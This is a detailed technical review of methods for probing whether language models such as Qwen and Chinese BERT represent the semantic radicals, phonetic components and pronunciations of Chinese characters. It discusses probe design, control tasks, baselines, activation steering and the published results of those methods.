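Researchers train a probe on a model's hidden states to test whether it represents the metal radical when it processes 铜 (copper) in an ordinary sentence. Such a probe is easy to build, but its results are hard to interpret. Radicals tend to correlate with meaning, which any good language model represents, so the probe may be detecting the meaning rather than the radical.

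### Building a linear probe

The researcher first chooses characters and labels each with its semantic radical, such as "water" for 湖 (hú, lake). Each character should have its own token, so that its bytes don't reveal the radical. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (Ji, Hu and Hu, 2026) probed Qwen models for pronunciation using 2,300 common characters with one reading each, and most of its design would also suit radicals.

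Some radicals have variant shapes, which complicates the labels. Li, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Component-Enhanced Chinese Character Embeddings*, converted 24 variants to their original forms, for example 氵 to 水 (water) and 扌 to 手 (hand). That makes sense for a study of meaning, but a feature for written form might respond to 氵 and not to 水. Their list also converts 月 to 肉 (flesh), which is right for 肿 (swollen) but wrong for 期 (a period of time). Labeling the shapes separately is safer, and they can be merged later if the results justify it.

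Next, the researcher runs the model on a short text containing each character and records the character's embedding and its hidden state after every layer. The text should not ask about radicals. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It probed 16 models for the letters of English words, measuring hidden states at the word itself in a neutral sentence, such as one saying that it contains the word "cat", and at the end of a prompt that asked for a letter. Asking for a letter added information at the end of the prompt, more so in larger models. The information at the word itself did not reliably grow with model size, and about 70% of it was already in the embedding. Starting the neutral sentence with "In the word" instead of "The word" also changed accuracy, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points.

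The probe itself has a list of weights w and a constant b for each radical. For a hidden state h, it computes a score for each radical k and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

score(k) = w_k · h + b_k

P(k | h) = exp(score(k)) / Σ_j exp(score(j))

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and the sum runs over all the radicals j. If the scores for water, wood and metal are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the probe's weights to raise the probability of the correct radical for the training characters, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change.

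The last step is to test the probe on characters left out of its training. High accuracy on the training characters is not good evidence, because a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels when each hidden state has more numbers than there are characters. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, and Ji and colleagues' set has only 2,300 characters. They therefore used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the characters into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. In a study of radicals, the simplified and traditional forms of a character, such as 铜 and 銅, should go in the same group, since a model probably represents them almost identically.

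Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer. Reporting only the layer with the best test score slightly inflates the result. Acharya and colleagues instead chose the layer using the other groups, and found that choosing by test score would have added up to 2 percentage points.

### Scoring radicals of unequal frequency

Plain accuracy can hide failure on rare radicals. Suppose 90 test characters have the water radical 氵 and 10 have the ice radical 冫. A probe that always predicts "water" is right 90% of the time without distinguishing the two radicals.

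The usual remedy is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each radical. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For water, precision is the share of the probe's "water" answers that are right, and recall is the share of water characters that it finds. The probe that always answers "water" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 for water, which gives an F1 of 0.95, but its F1 for ice is 0. Its macro-F1 is therefore only 0.47, because the rare radical counts as much as the common one.

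That equal weighting is a weakness when a radical has only two or three test characters, because a single answer can noticeably move the average. In the dataset from *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*, 692 of the 2,132 distinct components can't be tested at all because they occur in only one character, and a probe needs at least one character to train on and another to test on. A minimum of perhaps 20 characters per radical would be sensible, although it would exclude many rarer radicals.

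### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with a control task, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. Because the labels are random, the probe can only memorise them. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

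They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe, with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The extra flexibility hardly improved accuracy on the real labels but made the random ones much easier to memorise, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

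Selectivity means something different when the test characters are new. Most words in an English test set also occur in the training sentences, so memorised labels help the probe. They don't help with characters the probe has never seen, so the score on the control task falls to about chance. Selectivity then mostly measures how far a probe exceeds chance, which is still useful for comparing properties with different numbers of labels but no longer reveals much about memorisation.

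Selectivity can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that adds a learned prompt to the model predicted random labels with 74% accuracy, only 20 points below its accuracy on real labels. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the same study suggested the opposite.

A more basic problem for radicals is that a probe can be highly selective without detecting the radical itself. Giving characters random radicals breaks the labels' link to meaning as well as to form, so a probe that detected only meanings related to water would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property in question, but here it could reflect meaning alone.

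### Separating the water radical from watery meaning

Many characters with 氵 have meanings connected with water, such as 河 (hé, river), 汗 (hàn, sweat) and 洗 (xǐ, to wash). A probe trained on 河 could correctly label 湖 (hú, lake) as having 氵 just because the two characters have similar meanings. Testing the probe on new characters does not rule this out.

Li and colleagues found the same overlap by training simple character embeddings with and without a list of each character's components. In one of their two designs, adding the components made similarities between characters match a Chinese thesaurus better in ten of its twelve categories of meaning.

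Opaque characters, such as 错 (wrong) for the metal radical, can show whether a probe detects form or meaning. A probe for form should label 法 (fǎ, law) and 治 (zhì, to govern) as water characters, but a probe for meaning should not. 骄 (arrogant) provides the same test for the horse radical. The reverse cases are characters with a related meaning but without the radical, such as 川 (chuān, river), 雨 (yǔ, rain) and 井 (jǐng, a well) for water, or 鞍 (ān, saddle) for horse. Characters like 泉 (quán, a spring) are best left out, because 泉 has the full form 水 at the bottom, which makes its correct label debatable.

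The table shows invented results for two probes tested on 20 characters of each kind.

| Test characters | Example | Contain 氵? | Meaning probe answers "water" | Form probe answers "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watery meaning, with 氵 | 湖 lake | Yes | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Other meaning, with 氵 | 法 law | Yes | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Watery meaning, without 氵 | 川 river | No | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
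| Other meaning, without 氵 | 书 book | No | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

On the first and last rows alone, the meaning probe would be right 95% of the time and the form probe 92.5%, so the wrong probe would look slightly better. Over all four rows, the form probe is right 90% of the time and the meaning probe only 56%. An ordinary sample contains mostly characters like those in the first and last rows, especially for radicals with concrete meanings, so a probe that doesn't detect written form at all could still score high on it.

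The larger radicals should have enough opaque characters for testing. Chen and Zhao counted 9% of school characters as opaque, while *Semantic Radical Consistency in Incidental Chinese Vocabulary Learning* cites an estimate that about 44% of characters are transparent overall. The two figures probably use different definitions. Researchers can avoid choosing a cutoff by using the ratings from Su and colleagues. As the radical fits the character's meaning less well, a probe's accuracy should fall steadily if it detects meaning and stay about the same if it detects form. The ratings cover traditional characters, so a test in simplified script would need to leave out characters whose radical has changed.

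The groups must also be alike in other ways, since transparent characters tend to be more concrete. Su and colleagues also collected ratings of concreteness and familiarity, which can be used to match the groups. Even a property as simple as length can matter. In the English letter experiments, GPT-J scored 4 points higher when Sato and Sasano did not match tokens for it.

### Form-blind baselines and unseen meanings

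Another control is to train the same probe on word vectors that contain no information about written form, such as those from Word2vec. If the probe identifies radicals as well from these vectors as from Qwen's hidden states, the result for Qwen is not evidence that it represents written form.

Acharya and colleagues used a similar baseline for English, which they call a nuisance floor: the best score they could get from simple clues such as a word's length. The end of a neutral sentence seemed to contain information about the word's last letter when they compared their results with always guessing the most common answer, but not when they compared them with the floor. For radicals, a good floor would combine word vectors with a character's frequency and part of speech.

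A probe that beats this baseline may still be detecting meaning, because Qwen represents meaning far better than Word2vec does. A tougher baseline would be a probe trained on an English model's representations of English definitions of the characters, such as "a large area of water surrounded by land". These representations would contain much of each character's meaning and no information about its Chinese form, although they would miss how Chinese speakers use the character.

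Researchers can also hold out a whole group of meanings. The thesaurus that Li and colleagues used has twelve broad categories, so a researcher could train a probe on eleven and test it on the twelfth. For example, a water probe trained without any verbs could be tested on 洗 (to wash) and 浇 (jiāo, to water plants). The probe couldn't succeed through close synonyms, but washing still involves water, so the test works best together with opaque characters.

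The training characters matter as much as the test characters. A probe trained on an ordinary sample may rely on meaning because meaning predicts the radical well, even if the model also represents form. If that probe fails on 法 (law), that doesn't show that the model lacks information about form. A better training set would contain all four kinds of character from the table in equal numbers, so that meaning no longer predicts the label. The water radical probably has enough opaque characters for this, but many radicals that appear in fewer characters don't.

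No published study appears to have applied these controls to the semantic radical in a large Chinese-trained model. The closest results come from smaller models and from tests that do not distinguish the radical from other components.

### A component probe from spell-checking research

Chinese spelling mistakes often involve characters that look or sound alike, so researchers who build spell checkers want to know whether models represent how characters look and sound. In *Investigating Glyph-Phonetic Information for Chinese Spell Checking*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained a probe to judge whether one character contains another. For example, 称 (chēng, to call) contains 尔 (ěr, you) but not 产 (chǎn, to produce). The probe received the embeddings of both characters from a frozen model. In half of the 3,984 test pairs, one character did contain the other. The data split was meant to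 keep any character from appearing in both the training and test sets.

| Source of the embeddings | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 48.5% |
| Word2vec | 63.4% |
| Chinese BERT | 75.2% |
| Chinese RoBERTa, a variant of BERT | 75.9% |
| ChineseBERT, which also receives images of characters | 75.5% |

Word2vec never receives the form of a character, yet it scored 15 points above the random embeddings. Meaning probably explains part of this, since many characters that contain 木 (tree) have meanings related to trees. Component frequency may explain some of the rest. Common components such as 口 (mouth) appear in many true pairs, while the false pairs use components picked at random, so a probe could score higher by answering yes whenever the component is common.

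BERT scored another 12 points above Word2vec. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese models encode information about form, which is plausible. But the gap doesn't measure information about form alone, because BERT also represents meaning better than Word2vec does. The study has no test with opaque characters, which could separate the effect of form from that of meaning. It also used a non-linear probe, examined only embeddings, and did not report semantic radicals separately from phonetic components, so it cannot show that BERT has a direction for the water radical.

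Further training on spelling correction hardly changed the scores. BERT's rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, and RoBERTa's fell slightly. Either spelling correction doesn't require more information about components, or the models learned to correct mistakes in some other way.

A second experiment supports the latter explanation. Zhang and colleagues looked at sentences in which BERT preferred a wrong character when the misspelled one was hidden. When they then showed BERT the misspelled character, it switched to the right correction in 35% of cases without any training on spelling, compared with an estimated 16% for guessing. The misspelled character therefore gave BERT useful information, although this could have been its sound or its typical contexts as well as its form.

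After training on spelling correction, the figure rose to 92%. But 799 of the 824 pairs of wrong and right characters in the test set also occurred in the training set. When Zhang and colleagues removed this overlap, the figure fell to 42%, so the original score had mostly measured memory for particular pairs. Testing a radical probe on familiar characters could produce a misleading score for the same reason.

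### What the CNM-BERT scores measure

*CNM-BERT* reports a harder test, in which a model receives a single character and must identify all its components. Answers are scored by F1 over the set of components. If the correct components are 钅 and 同 but the model gives 钅 and 口, its precision and recall are both one half, so it scores 50 out of 100. The ordinary split tests characters that were not in the training set. The rare-character split trains on more common characters and tests on the least common group.

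| Model | Extra information it receives | Ordinary split | Rare characters | Characters outside the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-wwm-ext | None | 80.5 | 47.8 | 6.1 |
| MacBERT | None | 81.0 | 50.0 | 7.4 |
| SubChar-Pinyin | Codes for pronunciation | 80.7 | 49.6 | 21.5 |
| SubChar-Wubi | Codes for shape | 81.6 | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| ChineseBERT | Images and pinyin | 82.3 | 58.0 | 48.4 |
| CNM-BERT | Lists of components and their layout | 86.0 | 63.5 | 56.1 |

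BERT-wwm-ext, an ordinary Chinese BERT model, scored 80.5 on the ordinary split, but the test was probably not a probe in the usual sense. The paper describes a common "fine-tuning protocol" for all the models and never mentions freezing them. Fine-tuning changes a model's own weights, so the scores reflect what a model could learn about components with further training as well as what it already represented.

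However, fine-tuning on some characters can't directly teach a model the components of others. If the test characters were new, BERT-wwm-ext must have had information that helped it work out their components. That information could have been about form, meaning or sound. For example, a fine-tuned network could learn that characters for liquids usually contain 氵, and that characters pronounced tóng often contain 同. The paper reports no control for meaning. Its labels also cover all components, so the score of 80.5 doesn't show how well the model identified semantic radicals.

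The score is also surprisingly high compared with the 75% that BERT achieved on Zhang and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. The choice of characters may be part of the reason. The underlying dataset has 14,648 characters, but Chinese BERT's vocabulary covers only about 7,300. If the test had drawn evenly on the whole dataset, about half of the characters would have been unknown to the model, and even a perfect score on the other half would have given an average of only about 53. The ordinary split must therefore have contained mainly characters in the vocabulary.

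Some of the figures also conflict. The main results give BERT-wwm-ext a score of 12.4 for identifying the layout of characters outside its vocabulary, but a later comparison gives 34.2. The result for components needs to be repeated with frozen models before it can count as evidence of what BERT stores.

The fall from 80.5 to 47.8 on rare characters is still informative. If models learn about each character from the texts in which it appears, they should do worse on rare characters, which appear in fewer texts. But rare characters also tend to have rarer components, which are harder for any model to identify. The further fall to 6.1 reflects only the placeholder that replaces unknown characters.

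### Models that receive the form directly

A probe's failure to find radicals is hard to interpret without a positive control, a case in which the information is known to be present. Models that receive glyphs or components as input can provide one. If a probe can't find radicals even in these models, its failure on Qwen is little evidence that Qwen doesn't represent them.

*ChineseBERT* (2021) combines three embeddings for each character, based on its identity, its image and its pinyin. It should have been an ideal positive control for Zhang and colleagues' probe, but it scored 75.5%, no better than models without images. The probe apparently had access to the combined input, because ChineseBERT stood out in a companion test of pronunciation. The image embeddings may represent components in a way that the probe couldn't use, or the test may have been too insensitive to detect them. Either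 way, we can't tell from the other models' similar scores how much information about form they contain.

The CNM-BERT comparison has a similar weakness on common characters. On the ordinary split, models that received shapes or components scored only 1 to 6 points more than BERT-wwm-ext. Their advantage was large only for characters outside the vocabulary, where ordinary BERT had no information to use. SubChar-Pinyin spells characters by sound and receives no direct information about form, but it still scored 21.5 on those characters. Sound alone can evidently help a model guess components, presumably the phonetic ones. Tests that mix the two kinds of component therefore need to control for pronunciation as well as meaning.

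CNM-BERT receives each character's components as a tree, such as 钅 beside 同, and a small network combines their vectors from the bottom up. The tree comes from BabelStone, a public database of character decompositions. The paper cautions that the test labels may overlap substantially with this database. The high score would then show only that the model preserves information it was given. This matters less for a positive control, which only requires the information to be present, but it would seriously weaken a claim that the model had discovered components on its own.

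A simplified version of CNM-BERT would make a better control. It averages the vectors of a character's components before adding them to the input, so each component's vector is a term in a sum, and a sound linear probe should find it easily. This version can't distinguish characters that arrange the same parts differently, such as 杲 (gǎo, bright), with the sun above a tree, and 杳 (yǎo, dim), with the sun below it, but probing for the radical doesn't require layout information.

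Models that receive only images are a more demanding control, since nobody has divided the characters into parts for them. *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* found that, early in training, characters with the hand radical 扌 had an average similarity of 0.27 in the image model, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.002 in the model that received token numbers. The grass radical 艹 gave almost the same results. But characters that merely looked similar scored 0.28, so a probe on an image model would have to distinguish a shared radical from general visual resemblance.

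## Testing for pronunciation and the phonetic component

A model can represent a character's pronunciation without representing the component that hints at it. The characters 清 (clear) and 轻 (light in weight) are both pronounced qīng, but 清 contains 青 (qīng) and 轻 contains a simplified form of 巠 (jīng). 清 and 猜 (cāi, to guess) share 青 but have different initials and finals. Comparing these characters can therefore distinguish a pronunciation feature from a component feature, as comparing 铜 with 洞 and 童 does.

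| Character compared with 清 (qīng) | Would a pronunciation feature group them? | Would a component feature group them? |
|---|---|---|
| 蜻 qīng, dragonfly | Yes | Yes |
| 轻 qīng, light | Yes | No |
| 猜 cāi, to guess | No | Yes |
| 书 shū, book | No | No |

Only pairs like those in the two middle rows can distinguish the hypotheses, because pairs like those in the first and last rows would give the same result whichever feature a model had. Nearly all published measurements concern pronunciation, and none tests the middle-row pairs separately.

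### Judging whether two characters sound the same

Ji and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. Their benchmark, PinyinBench, contains 38,183 pairs, each with one true and one false sentence. They tested 17 models: 15 Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the audio-trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

In the main task, the true sentence states that two characters have the same initial, final and tone, as 包 (bāo, to wrap) and 胞 (bāo, cell) do. The false sentence replaces the second character with one that sounds different.

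| How the wrong character differs from 包 | Example | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, final and tone | 地 dì | 76.8% | 78.7% | 98.4% |
| Initial only | 刀 dāo | 67.7% | 67.1% | 92.3% |
| Final only | 悲 bēi | 66.7% | 69.1% | 90.7% |
| Tone only | 抱 bào | 54.7% | 55.7% | 72.7% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the two Qwen models could barely detect a difference in tone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored above 90% in every condition except tone. Knowledge may not explain the whole gap between DeepSeek and Qwen, because the models were tested differently. DeepSeek chose between two options, while a Qwen model passed if it gave the true sentence a higher probability than the false one.

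That scoring method makes the Qwen results sensitive to which characters often appear together. The models are more likely to choose the false sentence if its two characters form a more common written sequence than the two in the true sentence. Across all 23,742 items, an increase of one standard deviation in this frequency gap lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in how different the wrong character sounds raised it by only about 5 points. When the frequency gap was close to zero, the Qwen2.5 models were still right 57.5% to 77.5% of the time, so they have learned something about how characters sound.

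A second task tested the initial, final and tone separately, and tone was again generally the hardest. A third used characters with more than one pronunciation, such as 长. About 95% of the time, the largest Qwen models rejected pronunciations that a character never has. But every model was close to chance at choosing which of a character's real pronunciations was correct in a given word, and even DeepSeek scored only 55–59%. Ji and colleagues therefore used only characters with a single pronunciation when they examined the models' internals.

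### Where Qwen2.5 represents pronunciation

Using 2,300 common characters, Ji and colleagues trained separate linear probes for the initial, final and tone at each layer. They first reduced each hidden state to its 32 main directions of variation, which limits how much a probe can memorise. The table also includes the results of their steering experiment, described below.

| | Initial (22 classes) | Final (31 classes) | Tone (4 classes) |
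|---|---|---|---|
| Best macro-F1, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.258 | 0.169 | 0.487 |
| Best macro-F1, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.736 | 0.667 | 0.695 |
| Reported selectivity | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.482 |
| Average steering effect, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

All three properties can be clearly read from the larger model. However, the reported selectivity for finals is higher than the macro-F1, which is impossible if both figures are for the same model and prompt, because selectivity is macro-F1 minus the score on shuffled labels. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The conclusion that finals are readable still holds, but the apparent tie between initials and finals is unreliable.

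Probes could already identify tone quite well from the embedding, and later layers improved accuracy only modestly. Accuracy for initials and finals started much lower, rose sharply, and peaked deeper in the model. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, accuracy for initials peaked at layer 33 of 36.

Tone's early lead is partly due to its higher chance level. The figures for the 7B model imply that a probe trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.21 for tone and 0.03 for initials, because there are fewer tones than initials. If chance levels were similar in the smallest model, its best scores were about 0.28 above chance for tone and 0.23 for initials, a much smaller gap than the one between the raw scores.

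The prompt may also explain some of the late rise. Ji and colleagues presented each character alone and at the end of three prompts, "this character is", "the meaning of this character" and "the pronunciation of this character". The pronunciation prompt gave higher scores for initials and finals than either the meaning prompt or the character alone. After "the pronunciation of this character: 铜", a likely continuation is the pinyin. A probe on a late layer may therefore be partly reading the answer the model is about to write, as in the English spelling experiments. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Results for the character alone are less prone to this problem and would be a better guide to what the model represents in ordinary text.

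Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which also learned from audio, had higher probe scores than Qwen2.5-7B for all three properties. Audio contains no information about written components, so if audio training was the cause, a model can represent pronunciation better without learning more about the parts of characters. Probing the same two models for phonetic components would show whether knowledge of pronunciation and knowledge of components develop separately.

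### Changing the pronunciation inside the model

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information it detects, so Ji and colleagues also tried to change that information. Their method, activation steering, adds a vector to a hidden state as the model runs. To build a vector for changing the initial j into l, they took pairs such as 吉 (jí, lucky) and 梨 (lí, pear), which have the same final and tone. For each pair, they subtracted the first character's hidden state from the second's, then averaged the differences.

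They then gave the model a prompt that asks for a character with the same initial as 吉, and added the vector to the hidden state at 吉. If the vector works, the model should suggest characters that begin with l. The steering effect is the probability that the next character begins with l, minus the probability that it begins with j. An effect of zero means the two are equally likely. The experiment covered 40 changes of initial, 30 of final and 12 of tone.

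The average effect at the best strength for each change was 0.52 for initials, 0.40 for finals and 0.16 for tone. Choosing the best strength somewhat inflates these averages. The largest effect, 0.82, came from changing j to l. Vectors added in the middle layers worked best at about twice their original length and lost their effect when scaled up further. At layer 24 of 28, the average effect was negative for all three properties, perhaps because too few layers remained for the model to process the change.

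Tone vectors averaged about 144 pairs each, compared with 14 for initials and 10 for finals, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the weak result for tone. The prompt was partly responsible, since stating the source character's tone in it raised the effect to 0.25, though this was still smaller than the effects for initials and finals.

The effect also extended to characters not used to build the vectors. For six changes of initial, each vector came from only 16 to 29 characters, while the model's vocabulary had between 397 and 1,020 characters with the target initial. Of the remaining characters with that initial, 76–85% became more likely. This is good evidence that the vectors don't just promote a memorised list. However, characters with unrelated initials may also become more likely when those with the source initial become less likely, and the paper doesn't report how many did.

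### What these results say about components

Steering gives some evidence that Qwen represents pronunciation itself. Hundreds of characters begin with l, across many phonetic families, such as those of 里 (lǐ), 令 (lìng) and 龙 (lóng). A direction for one of these components would promote only its own family, so a direction that promotes most characters beginning with l must represent something more general, most likely the initial consonant.

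The probe results are more ambiguous because Ji and colleagues split their characters at random, keeping the proportions of each label equal, so members of one phonetic family could appear in both the training and test sets. If the probe is trained on 清, 请 and 情, all pronounced qing in some tone, and tested on 晴 (qíng, sunny), it could label 晴 correctly because the model represents its pronunciation or because it represents the shared component 青, and the scores can't distinguish these explanations.

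Shuffled labels don't solve this problem, just as they can't separate a radical from its meaning. A probe that relied entirely on components would also do well on real labels and badly on shuffled ones. The paper's appendices examine word frequency, similarity of sound, prompt wording and steering strength, but they don't analyze the results by phonetic family, so the families' contribution to the scores is unknown.

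The behavioural test has a related weakness. In the example with 包, the right answer 胞 contains 包, but so does 抱, the wrong character that differs only in tone. A model that encoded only which characters share a component could choose 胞 over 地 (dì), but it would have no basis for choosing 胞 over 抱. If many items are like this, shared components help in the easier conditions but not in the tone condition, making tone look harder than it is. In items where only the wrong character shares the target's component, that component would favour the wrong answer.

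This is an inference from the design, and the published examples don't show how common such items are. In the paper's other main example, the target 摆 (bǎi, to put) shares no component with the wrong character 白 (bái, white). The pronunciation test in the ChineseBabyLM challenge also has at least one such item. In one of the four pairs that Song and colleagues print, the sound-alike characters 交 and 郊 share a component. Counting shared components in both sets of items would be easy once the full lists are available.

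Some of the results do fit a model that relies on components. The models did worst on tone, and components are a poorer guide to tone than to initials and finals. In the 1993 count of common characters, about a third of those that shared their phonetic component's initial and final had a different tone.

The comparison between initials and finals, however, suggests that much of Qwen2.5-7B's knowledge of pronunciation comes from sources other than phonetic components, such as dictionaries and texts with pinyin. Ma and Gao's regularity counts imply that a phonetic component has the same initial as the character in about 50% of compounds and the same final in about 66%. If the model's knowledge of sound came mainly from components, finals should be easier than initials. Yet it did about equally well on both in the sentence task, and the probe and steering worked better for initials. This evidence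 is weak, since there are more finals to choose from than initials.

### The missing test

A better experiment would separate pronunciation from components in both directions. The first step is to keep each phonetic family together when splitting the characters into training and test sets, so that a probe tested on 晴 hasn't been trained on any character with 青. The probe could still learn the initial q from characters such as 秋 (qiū, autumn) and the final ing from characters such as 冰 (bīng, ice). If it scored about as well as it did with a random split, it would be reading pronunciation without relying on other characters in the same family.

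If the score falls, the researcher would need a control, because removing the family of 青 also removes many characters pronounced qing. The researcher could remove the same number of characters with similar pronunciations from a mixture of families and see whether the score falls as much.

In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) used a similar precaution in English. They trained probes to tell whether two words rhyme, and excluded rhyming pairs with the same last three letters, keeping pairs such as "night" and "kite". This prevented a probe from succeeding by matching the words' endings. The Chinese equivalent is a pair of characters that sound alike but share no component, such as 清 and 轻.

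Holding out phonetic families tests whether the model represents pronunciation. Testing whether it represents the phonetic component requires comparing characters that have different components but the same pronunciation. The families of 青 and 巠 suit this well because both include characters pronounced qīng and jīng.

| | Contains 青 | Contains 巠 |
|---|---|---|
| qīng | 清 clear | 轻 light |
| jīng | 精 refined | 经 to pass through |

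A researcher could train a probe to distinguish characters containing 青 from those containing 巠, using only characters pronounced qing, and then test it on characters pronounced jing. Pronunciation is the same within each set, so the probe should perform at chance if the model represents only sound. If the probe succeeds, the model has information that correlates with the component but not with the sound. For the reverse test, the researcher could use the same characters to train a probe to distinguish qing from jing among those containing 青, and then test it on those containing 巠, where recognising 青 doesn't help.

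One pair of families has too few characters for a reliable result, so the experiment would need to combine many pairs, with similar mixtures of tones, semantic radicals and frequencies. Many families will not qualify because all their common characters sound alike.

Meaning could still interfere in some families. 径 (jìng, path), 茎 (jīng, stem) and 颈 (jǐng, neck) all name long, narrow things, and some scholars think 巠 contributed to that meaning as well as the sound. This test therefore also needs the word-vector baseline proposed for radicals. No published study appears to have run either of these tests on a large Chinese-trained model.

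### An earlier comparison of form and sound

An older study tested both form and sound, though not with matched characters. Zhang and colleagues trained one probe to judge whether one character contains another, and a second to judge whether two characters have the same pronunciation, ignoring tone. For example, 称 (chēng, to call) matches 程 (chéng, journey) but not 产 (chǎn, to produce). The pronunciation probe received only the two characters' embeddings.

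On this task, ordinary Chinese models such as BERT scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and only ChineseBERT, which receives pinyin, did much better. The ordinary models scored about 75% when tested on whether a character contains a given component.

The scores alone suggest that these embeddings contained information about components but hardly any about pronunciation, which would be the opposite of what the Qwen results might suggest. But clues such as meaning and component frequency may have raised the component scores. The pronunciation test was also harder than predicting an initial, because the probe had to compare two unfamiliar characters without a list of possible sounds. It may have failed even though the embeddings contained some information about pronunciation.

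The result is slight evidence that the embeddings don't represent phonetic components. Many characters that sound alike share a phonetic component, so a probe that could detect shared components should have beaten chance. This probe did not, which suggests that much of the 75% came from radicals and other clues. The study covered only embeddings, where Ji and colleagues also found initials and finals to be weakly represented, so phonetic components could still appear in later layers of these models.

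### Small models trained on characters or pinyin

Models scored at chance on another test, for reasons that probably have little to do with sound. Zheng and Zhou trained small models (134 million parameters each) on Chinese Wikipedia, some on ordinary characters and others on the same text converted to pinyin with tone marks. The models then had to pick which of two characters has the same final as a third. For 诸 (zhū), the right answer is 辅 (fǔ) and the wrong one might be 返 (fǎn).

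On 600 such questions, the character models were right 48.1% of the time and the pinyin models 47.6% or 47.8%, depending on how long they had trained. Adding four worked examples to the prompt brought every score to between 49% and 50%.

The models trained on pinyin may have failed to match finals because of how the answers were tokenized. Each answer was a single token in both versions, so a pinyin model received fǔ as one number, with no sign that it ends in u. The models may also have been too small to follow the instruction. Zheng and Zhou conclude that the test doesn't establish whether the form of the input affects knowledge of sound. It is mainly useful as a warning that a model can fail a question about pronunciation even when its training text spells out every pronunciation.

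The pinyin models were worse at predicting text and choosing the right word in a sentence, partly because pinyin removes distinctions that characters make. For example, 权利 (rights) and 权力 (power) are both quán lì.

### How tokens hide sound in English

Liao and Shi studied a similar problem in English, where a token for a whole word doesn't show the letters that spell its sounds. They compared how well probes detected rhymes in normal words and in words split by slashes, such as b/o/y, which force the model to process each letter separately. Splitting the words raised accuracy at the best layer from 66% to 79% for GPT-2 and from 80% to 85% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Probes on random numbers scored about 50%.

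Liao and Shi also found that, for most of the models, probes in all but the earliest layers predicted syllable counts and pronunciation better for words whose tokens matched their syllables. "Musical" has the syllables mu-si-cal, but a tokeniser might split it into "mus" and "ical". Liao and Shi measure the mismatch as the share of the gaps between letters where only one of the two divisions has a break. "Musical" has six gaps and three disagreements, so its score is 0.5. The finding is a correlation, and words that tokenisers split awkwardly may be harder for other reasons. For example, they tend to have more related words in other languages, with varying spellings.

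The study covers only English, and Liao and Shi caution that applying its findings to languages like Chinese would take significant work. The syllable problem mostly disappears in Chinese, because a character stands for one syllable and Qwen gives most characters their own token. The hidden-spelling problem remains, and splitting a character into bytes barely helps with the phonetic component. The closest equivalent to splitting "boy" into b/o/y would be to replace 清 with 氵 and 青. If a probe could then predict the pronunciation more easily, that would show that the model can use a phonetic component it is given, but not that it represents the component when it receives 清 as a single token.

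### What models can do when they receive the components

Two studies trained small networks to predict pronunciation from components, which shows how much a model could gain from representing them. In *Hierarchical Character Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ngo and Chen (2019) trained networks on the component trees of 16,000 characters to predict Cantonese pronunciations. Ignoring tone, their best network got the whole syllable right for 43% of new characters. They left tone out because, as far as they knew, a character's structure doesn't directly determine it.

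Although the phonetic component was not labelled for the network, the settings that control how much of each part it keeps gave more weight to the right-hand part in 93% of left-right characters. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned where phonetic components usually are. However, the learning transferred poorly between scripts. A network trained without simplified characters got only 30% of them right.

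Ma and Gao compared small transformers, the type of network that modern language models use, with people. They asked 55 native Mandarin speakers to give the pronunciations of 60 characters that each appeared fewer than five times in a large collection of text. The phonetic components were familiar, since each appeared in more than four other characters. The transformers received the two components of each character and had to produce the initial and final of its pronunciation.

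| | Right syllable, ignoring tone |
|---|---|
| People | 45.3% |
| Transformers given the components | 42.1% |
| Transformers also given the components' pinyin | 47.4% |

The three scores are similar and unimpressive. Thirty of the 60 characters are pronounced like their phonetic component, so always copying the component's sound would score 50%. The people and the average network scored no higher than that, while the best network type reached 55%.

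People mostly copied the sound of the phonetic component. On average, 58% of their answers had its initial and final, and fewer than 2% used the sound of the semantic radical. People sometimes disagreed about which part of a character gives the sound. For 煔 (shān or qián, to sparkle), whose phonetic component is 占 (zhān), 36% answered zhan and 24% answered yan, the sound of the other part, 炎 (yán).

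People also seemed to draw on their knowledge of whole families. They gave a wider range of answers when fewer characters in a component's family sounded like the component, which simple copying wouldn't produce. They were also more accurate on more regular families, with a correlation of 0.62, though copying alone could explain this because it works better in those families. The networks were more accurate on regular families too, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.57.

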